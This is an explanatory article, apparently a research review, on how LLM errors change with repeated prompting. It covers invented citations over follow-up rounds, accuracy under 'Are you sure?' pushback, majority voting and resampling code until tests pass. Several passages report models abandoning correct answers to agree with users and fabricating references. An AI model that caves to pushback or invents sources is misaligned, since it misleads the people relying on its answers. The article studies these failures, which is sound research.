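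Ettien and colleagues conclude that the tools do not hallucinate more or less after repeated prompts, at least in short conversations, but their counts for the teach-back request suggest that two of the tools did.

| Tool | Round 1, invented | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 20 of 23 (87%) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 22 of 28 (79%) | 21 of 25 (84%) |
| Claude | 7 of 15 (47%) | 6 of 18 (33%) | 8 of 16 (50%) | 7 of 18 (39%) |
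| Copilot | 0 of 30 (0%) | 18 of 35 (51%) | 11 of 25 (44%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Gemini | 3 of 19 (16%) | 14 of 29 (48%) | 20 of 27 (74%) | 20 of 29 (69%) |
| Perplexity | 0 of 33 (0%) | 2 of 55 (4%) | 0 of 37 (0%) | 1 of 39 (3%) |
| OpenEvidence | 0 of 15 (0%) | 0 of 49 (0%) | 0 of 30 (0%) | No fourth round |
| All tools | 30 of 135 (22%) | 59 of 211 (28%) | 61 of 163 (37%) | 64 of 141 (45%) |
| All except OpenEvidence | 30 of 120 (25%) | 59 of 162 (36%) | 61 of 133 (46%) | 64 of 141 (45%) |

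### How much of the rise is real

Across all tools, the share of invented citations doubles from 22% to 45%, in line with the decline users describe, but part of the increase comes from a change in the mix of tools. OpenEvidence invented nothing, but its free version allowed only two follow-ups, so the fourth round has no articles from it. If it had supplied another 30 real articles, as it did in the third round, the overall share would have stayed at 37%. With OpenEvidence excluded from every round, the share rises until the third round and then levels off.

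The share still rises when the other five tools are given equal weight in every round, from 30% to 43%, 49% and 49%, so the mix does not explain the rest of the rise. Only Copilot and Gemini account for it. For those two combined, the share went from 6% in the first round to 59% in the fourth. For ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity combined, it went from 38% to 28%, 37% and 35%.

The evidence is also weaker than the total of 650 citations might suggest. All 120 Copilot citations came from seven librarians' conversations, and citations from the same conversation are not independent. A more cautious check counts responses instead of citations. Copilot's later responses contained about four citations on average, so if they were similar in length, the 44 invented citations must have been spread over at least 11 of the 21 later responses. If the order of responses within each conversation made no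 difference, the chance that none of the seven first responses would contain an invented citation is under 3%. This suggests that order mattered, but Copilot was singled out partly because its pattern was the most striking among the five tools that invented citations.

Ettien and colleagues did not report a test of whether invented citations became more common from round to round. Their analysis of variance compared tools and requests. Judging by the degrees of freedom they report, it used 40 values, one for each combination of five tools, two requests and four rounds, and treated the rounds as repeat measurements. Any change between rounds counted as noise, so the analysis could not have detected a trend. A separate analysis of the follow-up rounds compared new citations with repeated ones rather than real citations with invented ones.

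The second request could show whether the pattern holds for another topic. The results below are the totals for both requests minus the teach-back counts.

| Tool | Teach-back request, invented | Diet request, invented |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 82 of 101 (81%) | 43 of 76 (57%) |
| Claude | 28 of 67 (42%) | 9 of 71 (13%) |
| Copilot | 44 of 120 (37%) | 40 of 82 (49%) |
| Gemini | 57 of 104 (55%) | 40 of 49 (82%) |
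| Perplexity | 3 of 164 (2%) | 7 of 170 (4%) |

These totals combine all four rounds, so they can't show whether the share rose. Copilot and Gemini again invented many citations, but they may have done so from the start. Ettien and colleagues' conclusion covers both requests, so the diet request may have shown no rise. The most useful check would be the round-by-round counts for the diet request in their data, which they have posted on the Open Science Framework, an online archive.

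The diet request also asked for "real" articles, which Ettien and colleagues think may have helped somewhat. ChatGPT and Claude invented a smaller share of their articles than before, but Copilot and Gemini invented a larger share. The topic also changed, so the effect of the word "real" is unclear. When Ivgi and colleagues told models to list only facts they were sure of, nearly all the instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow requests) invented more.

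### Why asking for more is a different task

Even a clear rise across the four rounds would not establish a repetition effect, because only the last three used the same prompt. Copilot's share of invented articles rose only between the first and second rounds, when the word "additional" was added to the prompt, and then stayed at about half. Gemini's share kept rising, from 48% in the second round to about 70% in the third and fourth.

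The word "additional" rules out articles that a tool has already given. Suppose a chatbot can recall eight real articles on a topic and always lists five. In the first round, all five are real. In the second, it gives the remaining three and invents two, and in the third and fourth it invents all five. The share of invented articles rises from 0% to 40% and then to 100%, although the model has not changed.

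If the user instead asked the original question in four new conversations, this chatbot could give the same five real articles each time and invent nothing. If the user asked for 20 articles at once, it would invent 12 of them, the same number as in the four rounds. The number of invented articles depends on how many different articles the user wants, not on how many times the user asks.

The counts for Copilot and Gemini fit this explanation. Copilot gave 30 real citations in the first round and between 14 and 17 in each later one, but its lists stayed about the same length because invented citations replaced the missing real ones. Gemini's real citations fell from 16 to 7 in the third round and 9 in the fourth, while its lists grew longer. ChatGPT could not get much worse, since it had already invented 87% of its citations in the first round.

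Other tools repeated real articles when asked for more. Perplexity gave 324 real citations across both requests, but these referred to only 43 different sources. For the diet request, OpenEvidence gave the same six articles to all five librarians who used it. The counts of real citations in the table include such repeats, so the number of new real articles may have fallen faster than those counts.

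Besides running out of articles, there are other possible explanations. By the fourth round, the model's input also contained three earlier lists, and a model may build on invented titles it has already given. A tool might also search the web for its first answer and rely more on memory for the follow-ups. Ettien and colleagues do not report which answers involved a search, so we can't separate these explanations using their results.

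### Real articles return and invented ones change

In a larger test, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science. They repeated each original request several times, without the word "additional", and measured what share of the citations repeated a title the model had already given for the same request.

For GPT-5, 51% of the real citations were repeats, compared with 4% of the invented ones. For DeepSeek, the most accurate model, the figures were 58% and 23%. The most frequent titles were well-known papers, which probably appeared often in the models' training data. A model can therefore cite them again when a user starts again, but a request for additional articles rules them out.

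Similarly, the 125 citations ChatGPT invented for the librarians were all different, whereas its 52 real ones referred to only 29 sources. By the earlier definitions, most of the individual invented citations were random errors, even though ChatGPT's tendency to invent them was persistent. Comparing several answers may therefore expose an invented article more easily than an invented package name, which often reappeared in every rerun.

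### One long list instead of several short ones

If running out of real articles causes the increase, the same increase should appear when a user asks once for a longer list. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, asked nine open models to list 5, 10 or 15 references from memory on each of 50 computer science topics. The share of correct titles fell in all nine models as the list grew.

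These averages understate the fall in accuracy within a list, because a list of 10 includes the easier first five. For example, Qwen3-30B-Instruct got 55.2% of titles right in lists of five and 43.1% in lists of 10. If the first five were equally accurate in both, only 31.0% of the second five were right (2 × 43.1 − 55.2). The same method gives the accuracy of the third five.

| Model | First five titles correct | Second five | Third five |
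|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 55% | 31% | 17% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 53% | 32% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 46% | 41% | 34% |

This resembles the librarians' results for Gemini, except that the user didn't repeat the request. Chen and colleagues also found that the first two citations in a list were the most accurate, and suggest that models use up their most reliable memories early. But a model writing the tenth citation also has the first nine in its context, so earlier errors could contribute here too.

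When Ivgi and colleagues asked for lists longer than the facts allowed, the models usually gave correct answers first, then invented some, and finally repeated themselves. In every model and set of questions tested, the answers followed this order far more consistently than they would by chance.

Web search may only delay the problem. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT-5, with web search available, for articles on four cardiology topics. They used a separate conversation for each prompt and cleared the history between them. When they requested 10 references at a time, they found no invented ones.

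The librarians then requested one longer list per topic, with 11, 12, 14 and 22 references. Of these 59 references, 10 (17%) were invented. All 10 were among the 15 references that came after the eleventh place in their list, so two thirds of those later references were invented and none of the 44 earlier ones were. Nine of the 10 were in the 22-item list, which covered a newer research topic. The longer requests also excluded review articles, which made the task harder.

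ChatGPT-5 more likely invented references because it ran out of studies it could find or recall than because, as Di Febo and colleagues suggest, the request exceeded the evidence available. They had set the length of each list to match the number of clinical studies in a published review of the same topic, so at least 22 suitable studies existed for the longest list.

A model should reach that point sooner on less familiar topics. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o invented 6% of its citations on major depression, but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. A user who keeps asking for articles on an obscure subject may therefore get invented citations in the first answer, which leaves less room for the rate to rise in later ones.

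Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent relationship between the length of the list and the share of invented citations when they asked for 10, 20 or 30 references at a time. Their shortest list already had 10 references, so they could have missed a decline in accuracy over the first few references. Some of their models were also much larger than those that Chen and colleagues tested, and may have memorized enough real references to fill a longer list.

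*ListQA* (2026) tested models on factual questions with three to eight answers. They typically scored only one to three percentage points lower on questions with more than three answers. The questions asked for a limited number of existing facts, so they were less likely to require answers beyond what the models had learned. The difference could also arise because the three-answer questions were easier.

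Invented references remain a problem in some newer models. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* found that 28% of 300 references on neurocritical care from GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 did not exist. *Trust, truth and transparency* found that five of nine tools invented no sources for surgical information, but 34% of Grok 3's were invented. A new version of the librarians' test could therefore show no change in some tools only because they rarely invent references, as with Perplexity and OpenEvidence in 2024.

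## Asking the same question again in one conversation

Asking a question again in the same conversation changes the model's input, which now includes the first answer, so the argument that the error rate must stay the same no longer applies. Having that answer in the input may lead the model to repeat it. But people often ask again because they doubt an answer, so a model trained on human writing may treat the second request as a sign that the first answer was wrong. These effects oppose each other, so only experiments can show whether errors become more common.

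Three kinds of experiment are easy to confuse. Some repeat the question within one prompt, before the model has answered. Some ask it again after the model answers, without commenting on the answer. Others challenge the answer, for instance by asking "Are you sure?"

### Repeating the question inside one prompt

Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024), in *Asking Again and Again*, gave five models 500 questions from each of three reading comprehension datasets. They wrote each question one, three or five times in the prompt, usually with a passage containing the answer. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. The largest gain was for Llama 3.1 8B answering without the passage, where repeating the question raised accuracy on one dataset from 24% to 30%. Some of that gain is probably chance, because it was the largest of 120 comparisons.

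*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) reports much clearer gains. The three Google researchers repeated the whole prompt, including any lists or answer options, and tested seven models from four companies. When the models answered without reasoning first, accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 tests and fell significantly in none. At their threshold (p < 0.1), chance alone would produce three or four significant falls.

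They attribute the gains to the fact that these models process text from left to right, interpreting each word using only the words before it. If the answer options come before the question, the model first processes them without the question as context. When the prompt is repeated, the second copy of the options comes after the first copy of the question, so the model can use the question to interpret them. The gains were very large in some artificial tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, for example, improved from 21% to 97% at finding the 25th name in a list of 50. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so the extra length was not the reason.

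Repetition made little difference when the models reasoned step by step, with five significant gains, one loss and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues expected this, because such reasoning often begins by restating the question. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Qwen2.5-32B. Repeating the question raised its average accuracy by 3.09 percentage points with prompts that required a direct answer, but by only 0.67 points with default prompts.

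Reading the same words twice therefore doesn't seem to confuse a model. However, the model answers only once in these tests, so they don't show what happens when a user sends a prompt ten times.

### Asking again without a challenge

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) compared different ways of continuing the same conversation. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, first answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right (59.5%). Tran then sent one of several follow-up messages. The model always output its most likely next token, so random sampling could not change the answers.

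| Second message | Right answers that became wrong (of 119) | Wrong answers that became right (of 81) | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request to answer again, but to change the answer only if sure it was wrong | 5 | 0 | 57% |
| "Again, briefly" | 12 | 4 | 55.5% |
| Agreement, then a request to answer again | 8 | 2 | 56.5% |
| "I think that's wrong" | 71 | 12 | 30% |
| A statement of the right answer | 10 | 57 | 83% |

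The model lost a few of its right answers when asked again and more than half of them when explicitly challenged. The smaller loss may not come from the doubt that repeating a question implies, since it was about as large when the user had just agreed with the answer. It could also be due to chance. If answers were equally likely to change from right to wrong and from wrong to right, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur about 8% of the time.

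Tran also sent the first message in the table to other models. Of 2,400 first answers across 12 combinations of model and dataset, 44 changed from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right, so accuracy barely changed. The message discouraged changes, so a neutral request might have produced more, but the nearly equal counts are evidence against a general rise in errors at the second request.

Models seem to answer more consistently when they can see their earlier answer. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 198 difficult science questions. When the model answered the same question in two separate calls, its answers differed 22.4% of the time. When it was shown its earlier answer and told to answer again, it changed only 8.8% of its answers. When told to reconsider, it changed 16.7%.

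This consistency also preserves mistakes. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), a model twice answered questions it was uncertain about. It corrected 21.4% of its wrong answers when its earlier reply was not in the context, but only 8.5% when it was. A user who wants an independent second answer is therefore better off opening a new chat.

A new chat won't remove a persistent error, though. By the tenth turn, repeated requests had corrected only three of Qwen's 81 wrong answers, and asking the original question in a new chat had corrected none. The new-chat result is unsurprising, because without random sampling a new chat should reproduce the first answer.

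### Nine rounds of "Think again"

The most detailed study of repeated challenges is *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, by He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025). They asked GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 1.5 Flash 2,985 multiple-choice mathematics questions at a temperature of zero. After the first answer, they sent the same short follow-up nine times, either "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong".

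| Follow-up | GPT-4.1-nano, first turn | GPT-4.1-nano, lowest later turn | Gemini 1.5 Flash, first turn | Gemini 1.5 Flash, lowest later turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Think again" | 30.3% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 30.1% |
| "Are you sure?" | 31.6% | 26.8% | 41.4% | 36.4% |
| "You are wrong" | 31.5% | 19.1% | 41.0% | 29.1% |

Choosing the lowest of nine turns exaggerates the falls somewhat, and He and colleagues give no error bars. But each model's first-column scores give a rough measure of the noise, because they come from the same questions before any follow-up. They differ by at most 1.3 percentage points, much less than the falls of about 5 to 12 points.

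The team also ran a control in which Gemini received each of 500 questions nine more times without any follow-up phrase. Its accuracy varied by only 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points between turns. With 500 questions, the control could have missed a fall of a point or two, but not one like the 10-point fall after "Think again", so the challenge seems to affect accuracy far more than the repetition does.

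The test format probably made the models' answers less stable. The models had to reply with a single letter, so they could not work through the problem when told "Think again". GPT-4.1-nano's initial accuracy was also not far above the 20% expected from guessing among five options, and "You are wrong" lowered it to that level.

In a smaller test, two stronger models reasoned step by step, and each of five follow-ups also included a reworded version of the question. GPT-4o's accuracy on general knowledge questions fell from 88.6% to 86.1% with "Think again" and from 89.5% to 84.1% with "You are wrong". Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on the mathematics questions fell much further, from 80.4% to 50.0% with "You are wrong". Reasoning therefore didn't always prevent a large drop in accuracy, although the rewording may have caused some of these errors.

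### Where accuracy settles

He and colleagues describe these changes with a two-state Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. Here the states are "right" and "wrong". Let a be the chance that a right answer turns wrong at the next turn, and b the chance that a wrong answer turns right. If the current accuracy is x, the next is

x_next = (1 − a)·x + b·(1 − x)

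Accuracy stops changing when the right answers lost equal the wrong answers corrected, or a·x = b·(1 − x). Solving for x gives the long-run accuracy:

p = b / (a + b)

Suppose a is 6% and b is 4%, so p is 0.04 / 0.10, or 40%. If 80 of 100 answers are right, then on the next turn an average of 4.8 of them become wrong and 0.8 of the 20 wrong answers become right, which lowers the total to 76. If only 10 are right, 0.6 become wrong and 3.6 of the 90 wrong answers become right, which raises the total to 13.

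| Number of follow-ups | Accuracy, easy questions | Accuracy, hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 76% | 13% |
| 2 | 72% | 16% |
| 5 | 64% | 22% |
| 9 | 55% | 28% |
| Long run | 40% | 40% |

A model that is equally likely to switch its answer on easy and hard questions gets worse on the easy ones and better on the hard ones. A user who mostly asks questions the model can answer will see its accuracy decline.

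GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy did rise on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, from about 10% to about 12%. Random switching could explain this rise without any self-correction. Suppose a model switches at random between five options. Every switch away from the right answer is a loss, but a switch away from a wrong answer has only a one in four chance of reaching the right one. So b is a quarter of a, and p is 20%, the same as guessing. A model that starts at 10% will therefore improve.

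In fresh contexts, gains and losses of correct answers balance at the model's existing accuracy. For example, the formula gives 82% for GPT-4's radiation and cancer biology exam, where the switching rates were 4% and 18%, and the model's actual score was about 81%. A challenge can upset this balance by raising the rate of switching from right to wrong (a) more than the rate of switching from wrong to right (b).

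He and colleagues do not report a and b, but the ratio between them follows from their long-run accuracies. For Gemini and "Are you sure?", the long-run accuracy is 25.8%, so a right answer was about 2.9 times as likely to turn wrong as a wrong answer was to turn right. For GPT-4.1-nano and "You are wrong", the accuracy is 21.8% and the ratio is 3.6, close to the 4 for random switching.

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) gives both rates for a Qwen model and a Llama model. Under several kinds of pushback, the models replaced 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers with wrong ones, respectively, but corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong answers. If those rates stayed constant, accuracy would eventually settle at about 23% for Qwen and 25% for Llama.

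The rates probably don't stay constant, because a model tends to switch first on questions it is unsure about and may never switch on those it knows well. A chain with one a and one b for every question doesn't account for these differences and can predict too large a fall. Gemini's accuracy also never fell below 36.4% in nine rounds of "Are you sure?", far above the predicted 25.8%. At that pace, it would take roughly 60 rounds to come within a percentage point of the prediction. Even at the ninth round of "Think again", the chain's prediction was off by 3.8 percentage points for Gemini, though by only 0.4 for GPT-4.1-nano.

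### When a challenge helps

Newer models respond to challenges in very different ways. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They replayed each conversation with and without a line of pushback, but otherwise identical, to isolate the pushback's effect. This control matters because models also change answers without pushback. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so up to 26% of the time on longer arithmetic problems.

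Six of the models answered arithmetic problems with known solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually improved after pushback because it redid the calculation. It showed calculations in 15% of replies without pushback, but in 70% to 91% of replies to four of the six polite forms of pushback. Between 85% and 94% of those recalculated replies ended with the right answer.

Claude Haiku 4.5 switched to the user's answer more often. When the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, it switched in 98% of replies without visible working. It also changed right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 percentage points. Asking a model to redo its working may therefore be safer than just telling it that it is wrong, although Huang and Zhang did not test this directly.

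They also asked models about moral dilemmas with no agreed right answer. A mild challenge had an effect about 37 percentage points larger on dilemmas where a model's repeated answers were split than on dilemmas where its answers always agreed. This supports the objection to using one switching rate for every question. Claude Opus 5 hardly changed its verdicts on either kind of dilemma.

Under pressure, models also shifted towards "no" on yes-or-no questions. If prompts in the grammar experiments shared a conversation, a similar shift could explain why Bard got better at rejecting faulty sentences and worse at accepting correct ones. But those prompts contained no pushback, so the connection is speculative.

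Model size may matter too. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compared how often pushback made models abandon right answers with how often it made them correct wrong ones. The ratio of the first rate to the second fell as models grew, and reached one at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Equal rates lead to a long-run accuracy of 50%, so a model that starts above 50% still gets worse. Not every model of that size reaches a ratio of one. In Tran's test, "I think that's wrong" made Qwen2.5-7B abandon 60% of its right answers and correct 15% of its wrong ones, a ratio of about four.

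When a model is already very accurate, changing even a few right answers to wrong ones can cancel the gains from correcting errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, describes a comparison in which models tried to correct their own answers without outside help. GPT-3.5 was right 66% of the time and corrected 26.8% of its errors. The strongest model was right 94% of the time and corrected 16.7%. By the formula above, GPT-3.5 would have to lose about 14% of its right answers to cancel its gains, while the stronger model would have to lose only about 1%.

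Asking again can still improve accuracy if a model corrects enough of its mistakes. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), one model corrected 62% to 70% of its wrong answers to answerable questions, largely regardless of how the user questioned them. A model that started at 80% accuracy and corrected errors at this rate would improve unless it also changed more than about one in six of its right answers to wrong ones.

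A detailed argument for a wrong answer is a harder test than a short expression of doubt. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave seven leading models such arguments after they had answered general knowledge questions correctly. The models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers, depending on the model. Users who explain why they think a correct answer is wrong may therefore lead a model to abandon it.

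### How earlier mistakes carry forward

Mistakes left in a conversation can also affect later answers. In 2023, researchers coined the term "hallucination snowballing" for cases where a model gives a wrong answer and then makes further false claims to support it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested a related effect by planting mistakes in a model's earlier replies.

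Sinha and colleagues gave each model a list of words, each with a number attached. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They then rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only whether the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, so an old mistake did not automatically make the next answer wrong.

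The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were. A long history affected larger models less, and the largest were almost perfect after 100 turns if the history contained no errors, but even they became less accurate when it contained some. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to follow a history full of errors with more errors.

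The experiment shows that a model's past errors can cause new ones. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. In models that did not reason, removing the earlier turns reduced the effect, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. Each turn involved a new calculation, so the experiment did not test whether a model becomes less accurate when someone repeats the same question.

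The longer conversations in *HalluHard* are closer to ordinary use, but they don't isolate the effect of repeating a question. Each had three turns, and another language model wrote the follow-up questions. The hallucination rate rose from turn to turn for legal, medical and research questions, but fell for coding. *HalluHard* attributes the rise to models building on their earlier mistakes, and the fall to coding questions becoming narrower. But the follow-ups in the other three areas may have become harder, so the rise doesn't show that earlier mistakes were responsible.

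The incorrect references that recurred in later turns are more direct evidence. GPT-5.2 repeated the largest share of its incorrect references, about a fifth, and DeepSeek-Reasoner repeated the smallest. Unlike in the Qwen3 experiment, reasoning did not prevent this. GPT-5 repeated 5.4% of its incorrect references without reasoning and 9.4% with it. Most of the incorrect references did not recur, so many of the later mistakes were probably new.

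A model may be more likely to repeat a mistake when the conversation contains more copies of it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small models that used software tools and tended to repeat a command that had just failed. When the error message quoted the failed command, so that the command appeared twice in the conversation instead of once, the models were roughly twice as likely to repeat it. Telling the models not to repeat failed commands had no detectable effect.

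Each time a user repeats a question and gets the same wrong answer, the conversation gains another copy of that answer. If the same mechanism applies, the model will be more likely to repeat the error on the tenth request than on the second. But repetition would reinforce a right answer in the same way, so this effect alone would not raise the error rate.

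## Using many answers at once: agreement, voting and selection

People and programs often combine several answers into one. For one well-known test, Google had its Gemini Ultra model answer each question 32 times and counted only the most frequent answer. A combined answer can become less reliable as the number of answers grows, even though, in fresh contexts, later answers are no more likely to be wrong than the first.

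### When a majority vote makes the answer worse

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly on 40% of draws. A majority vote of three draws is right only if at least two of them are right, which has a probability of 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6, or about 35%. The vote is therefore wrong about 65% of the time, compared with 60% for a single draw.

| Draws in the vote | Vote wrong if each draw is right 40% of the time | Vote wrong if each draw is right 60% of the time |
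|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Voting strengthens whichever answer the model already gives most often, so keeping only the more frequent answers in the grammar tests increased the models' bias towards yes.

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote with less than half of the draws. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and six different wrong answers 10% of the time each, a large vote will nearly always be right. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves more generally that as the number of draws grows, the chance that the vote picks anything other than the model's most frequent answer shrinks exponentially toward zero. It shrinks faster when the gap between the two most frequent answers is wider.

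### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

Most sets of questions include some that voting helps and some that it harms. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) found that the accuracy of GPT-3.5's votes on several tests rose and then fell as they added draws. In one test, the model chose between four verdicts on each of 500 factual claims. On one of the easier claims, it gave the right verdict on 67% of draws. On a harder one, it gave the right verdict on 34% and a particular wrong verdict on 56%, so a vote over many draws would almost always be wrong.

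An example with two kinds of yes-or-no question shows how the rise and fall happen. Suppose 60% of the questions are easy and each draw gets them right 85% of the time, while the other 40% are hard and each draw gets them right 40% of the time.

| Draws in the vote | Wrong on easy questions | Wrong on hard questions | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 60% | 33.0% |
| 3 | 6% | 65% | 29.6% |
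| 5 | 3% | 68% | 28.9% |
| 11 | 0.3% | 75% | 30.3% |
| 21 | Nearly 0% | 83% | 33.0% |
| 101 | Nearly 0% | 98% | 39% |

Five draws give the best result, 21 do no better than one, and 101 do clearly worse. Adding two draws can change the result only if the existing vote was decided by a single draw. If each draw is right with probability q, going from k draws to k + 2, where k is odd, changes the chance of a right vote by

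C(k, m) × [q(1 − q)]^m × (2q − 1), where m = (k + 1)/2

Here C(k, m) is the number of ways to choose m draws out of k. The last factor is positive if q is above a half and negative if it is below. The middle factor determines how quickly the changes fade. Since q(1 − q) is about 0.13 for the easy questions and 0.24 for the hard ones, close votes soon become rare on the easy questions but remain common on the hard ones. Going from one draw to three gains 8.9 percentage points on the easy questions and loses 4.8 on the hard ones. Going from five to seven gains only 1.5 points on the easy questions and loses 2.8 on the hard ones.

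Chen and colleagues also give a formula for the best number of draws in such a mixture. Here it gives 5.2, which agrees with the table. But their printed conditions for when accuracy rises and then falls contain a mistake. For this mixture, the conditions imply a steady rise, which contradicts both the calculation above and their own simulation of questions with success rates of 85% and 40%.

Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, confirms the explanation and extends it to any mixture of yes-or-no questions. A model's average accuracy on single draws is a poor guide to the accuracy of its votes. If a model is right on 75% of draws for every question, voting over more draws raises its accuracy towards 100%. If it is always right on three quarters of the questions and always wrong on the rest, voting changes nothing. If it is always right on seven questions in twelve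 and right on 40% of draws for the other five, single draws are again 75% accurate, but the accuracy of large votes falls to 58%.

Liu also proves that ten graded draws per question are enough to estimate accuracy for votes of up to ten draws, but not in general for larger votes. So a team that sees accuracy improve up to ten draws can't assume it will keep improving up to a hundred.

Voting also can't recover an answer that the model never gives. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) drew 16 answers to each of 150 questions from three models. On average, the vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 answers was right 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the 16 answers included a right one in only 43% of cases. In the other 57%, no method of choosing among them could have produced a right answer.

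### Repeating until an answer passes a check

Another way to use many answers is to keep asking until one passes a check. Programmers do this when they rerun a coding prompt until the program passes its tests. If the check sometimes accepts wrong answers, each extra attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to pass.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) using HumanEval, a set of programming problems with a few tests each. They drew at least 200 programs per problem from each model, checked them with the original tests, and then ran a much larger set of tests to find incorrect programs that had passed. One such program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed the mistake because they used only whole numbers.

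The share of false passes rose with the number of attempts allowed, even though each attempt is independent of the ones before. This happened because the later attempts went mostly to hard problems, as in the invented log of coding prompts, and a program that passes on a hard problem is more likely to be wrong.

Suppose a user has 80 easy problems and 20 hard ones. On an easy problem, each attempt has an 80% chance of producing a right answer that passes the check and a 1% chance of producing a wrong answer that passes. On a hard problem, these chances are 2% and 8%. The check rejects all other answers, and the user stops at the first answer that passes.

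| Attempts allowed | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.4 | 2.4 | 3.6% |
| 2 | 76.9 | 4.0 | 4.9% |
| 5 | 80.6 | 7.5 | 8.6% |
| 20 | 82.5 | 15.0 | 15.4% |

On a hard problem, 80% of passing answers are wrong, whether they come on the first attempt or the twentieth. The overall share of wrong answers rises with more attempts only because more of the accepted answers come from hard problems. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, two attempts are best in this example, because later attempts add more harm than benefit.

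Stroebl and colleagues made the same calculation for real models. When they set the harm of a false pass at four times the benefit of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared. False passes increased sharply for Llama 3.1 70B but much more gradually for Code Llama, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

Better checks reduce the problem. A program that checks mathematical proofs does not accept a false one, so extra attempts can only help. The models in this experiment are also old, and tests would miss fewer errors with a newer model that makes fewer of them. But for any model, the accuracy of the accepted answers on a given problem can't exceed the share of passing answers that are right.

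In a later experiment, *Studying How Configurations Impact Code Generation in LLMs*, Donato, Mariani and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o ten times to write each of 548 short pieces of Java code, at four temperatures. The share of answers that passed the tests hardly changed, from 36.4% at a temperature of zero to 37.7% at 2. But over repeated attempts, the model produced at least one passing answer for more tasks at higher temperatures. At zero, it failed one fairly simple task all ten times, repeating many of the same mistakes.

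This experiment can't show how many of the extra passes were false, because the same tests both selected and graded the code. On average, the tests ran 97% of the lines in the original programs, but a test can run a faulty line without revealing the fault. Donato and colleagues therefore call the passing programs plausible rather than correct.

Users who repeat a question until the answer looks right are also applying an imperfect check. Hallucinations are plausible by definition, so this check may accept many of them, especially on questions the model rarely answers correctly.

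### Using disagreement to find errors

Asking for several answers to the same prompt can also reveal errors, because guesses tend to differ. If a model gives three different dates for one person's birthday, we know that at least two are wrong, which we couldn't tell from a single answer.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) apply this idea to longer texts in *SelfCheckGPT*. They had a GPT-3 model write 238 encyclopedia-style passages, mostly about people, then drew 20 more versions of each at a temperature of 1. In one form of the method, a language model judges whether each of the 20 versions supports each sentence of the original. Each judgment scores 0 for yes, 1 for no and 0.5 for an unclear reply, and a sentence's hallucination score is its average across the 20 versions. If 15 versions don't support a sentence and five do, it scores 0.75.

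Human reviewers found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. SelfCheckGPT identified these errors better than methods based on token probabilities. It needs only the text of the answers, so it also works with services that don't reveal those probabilities.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested on questions with sentence-length answers, measures disagreement in a different way. The method draws ten answers and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. In the simplest version, the entropy is

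−Σ p_c ln p_c

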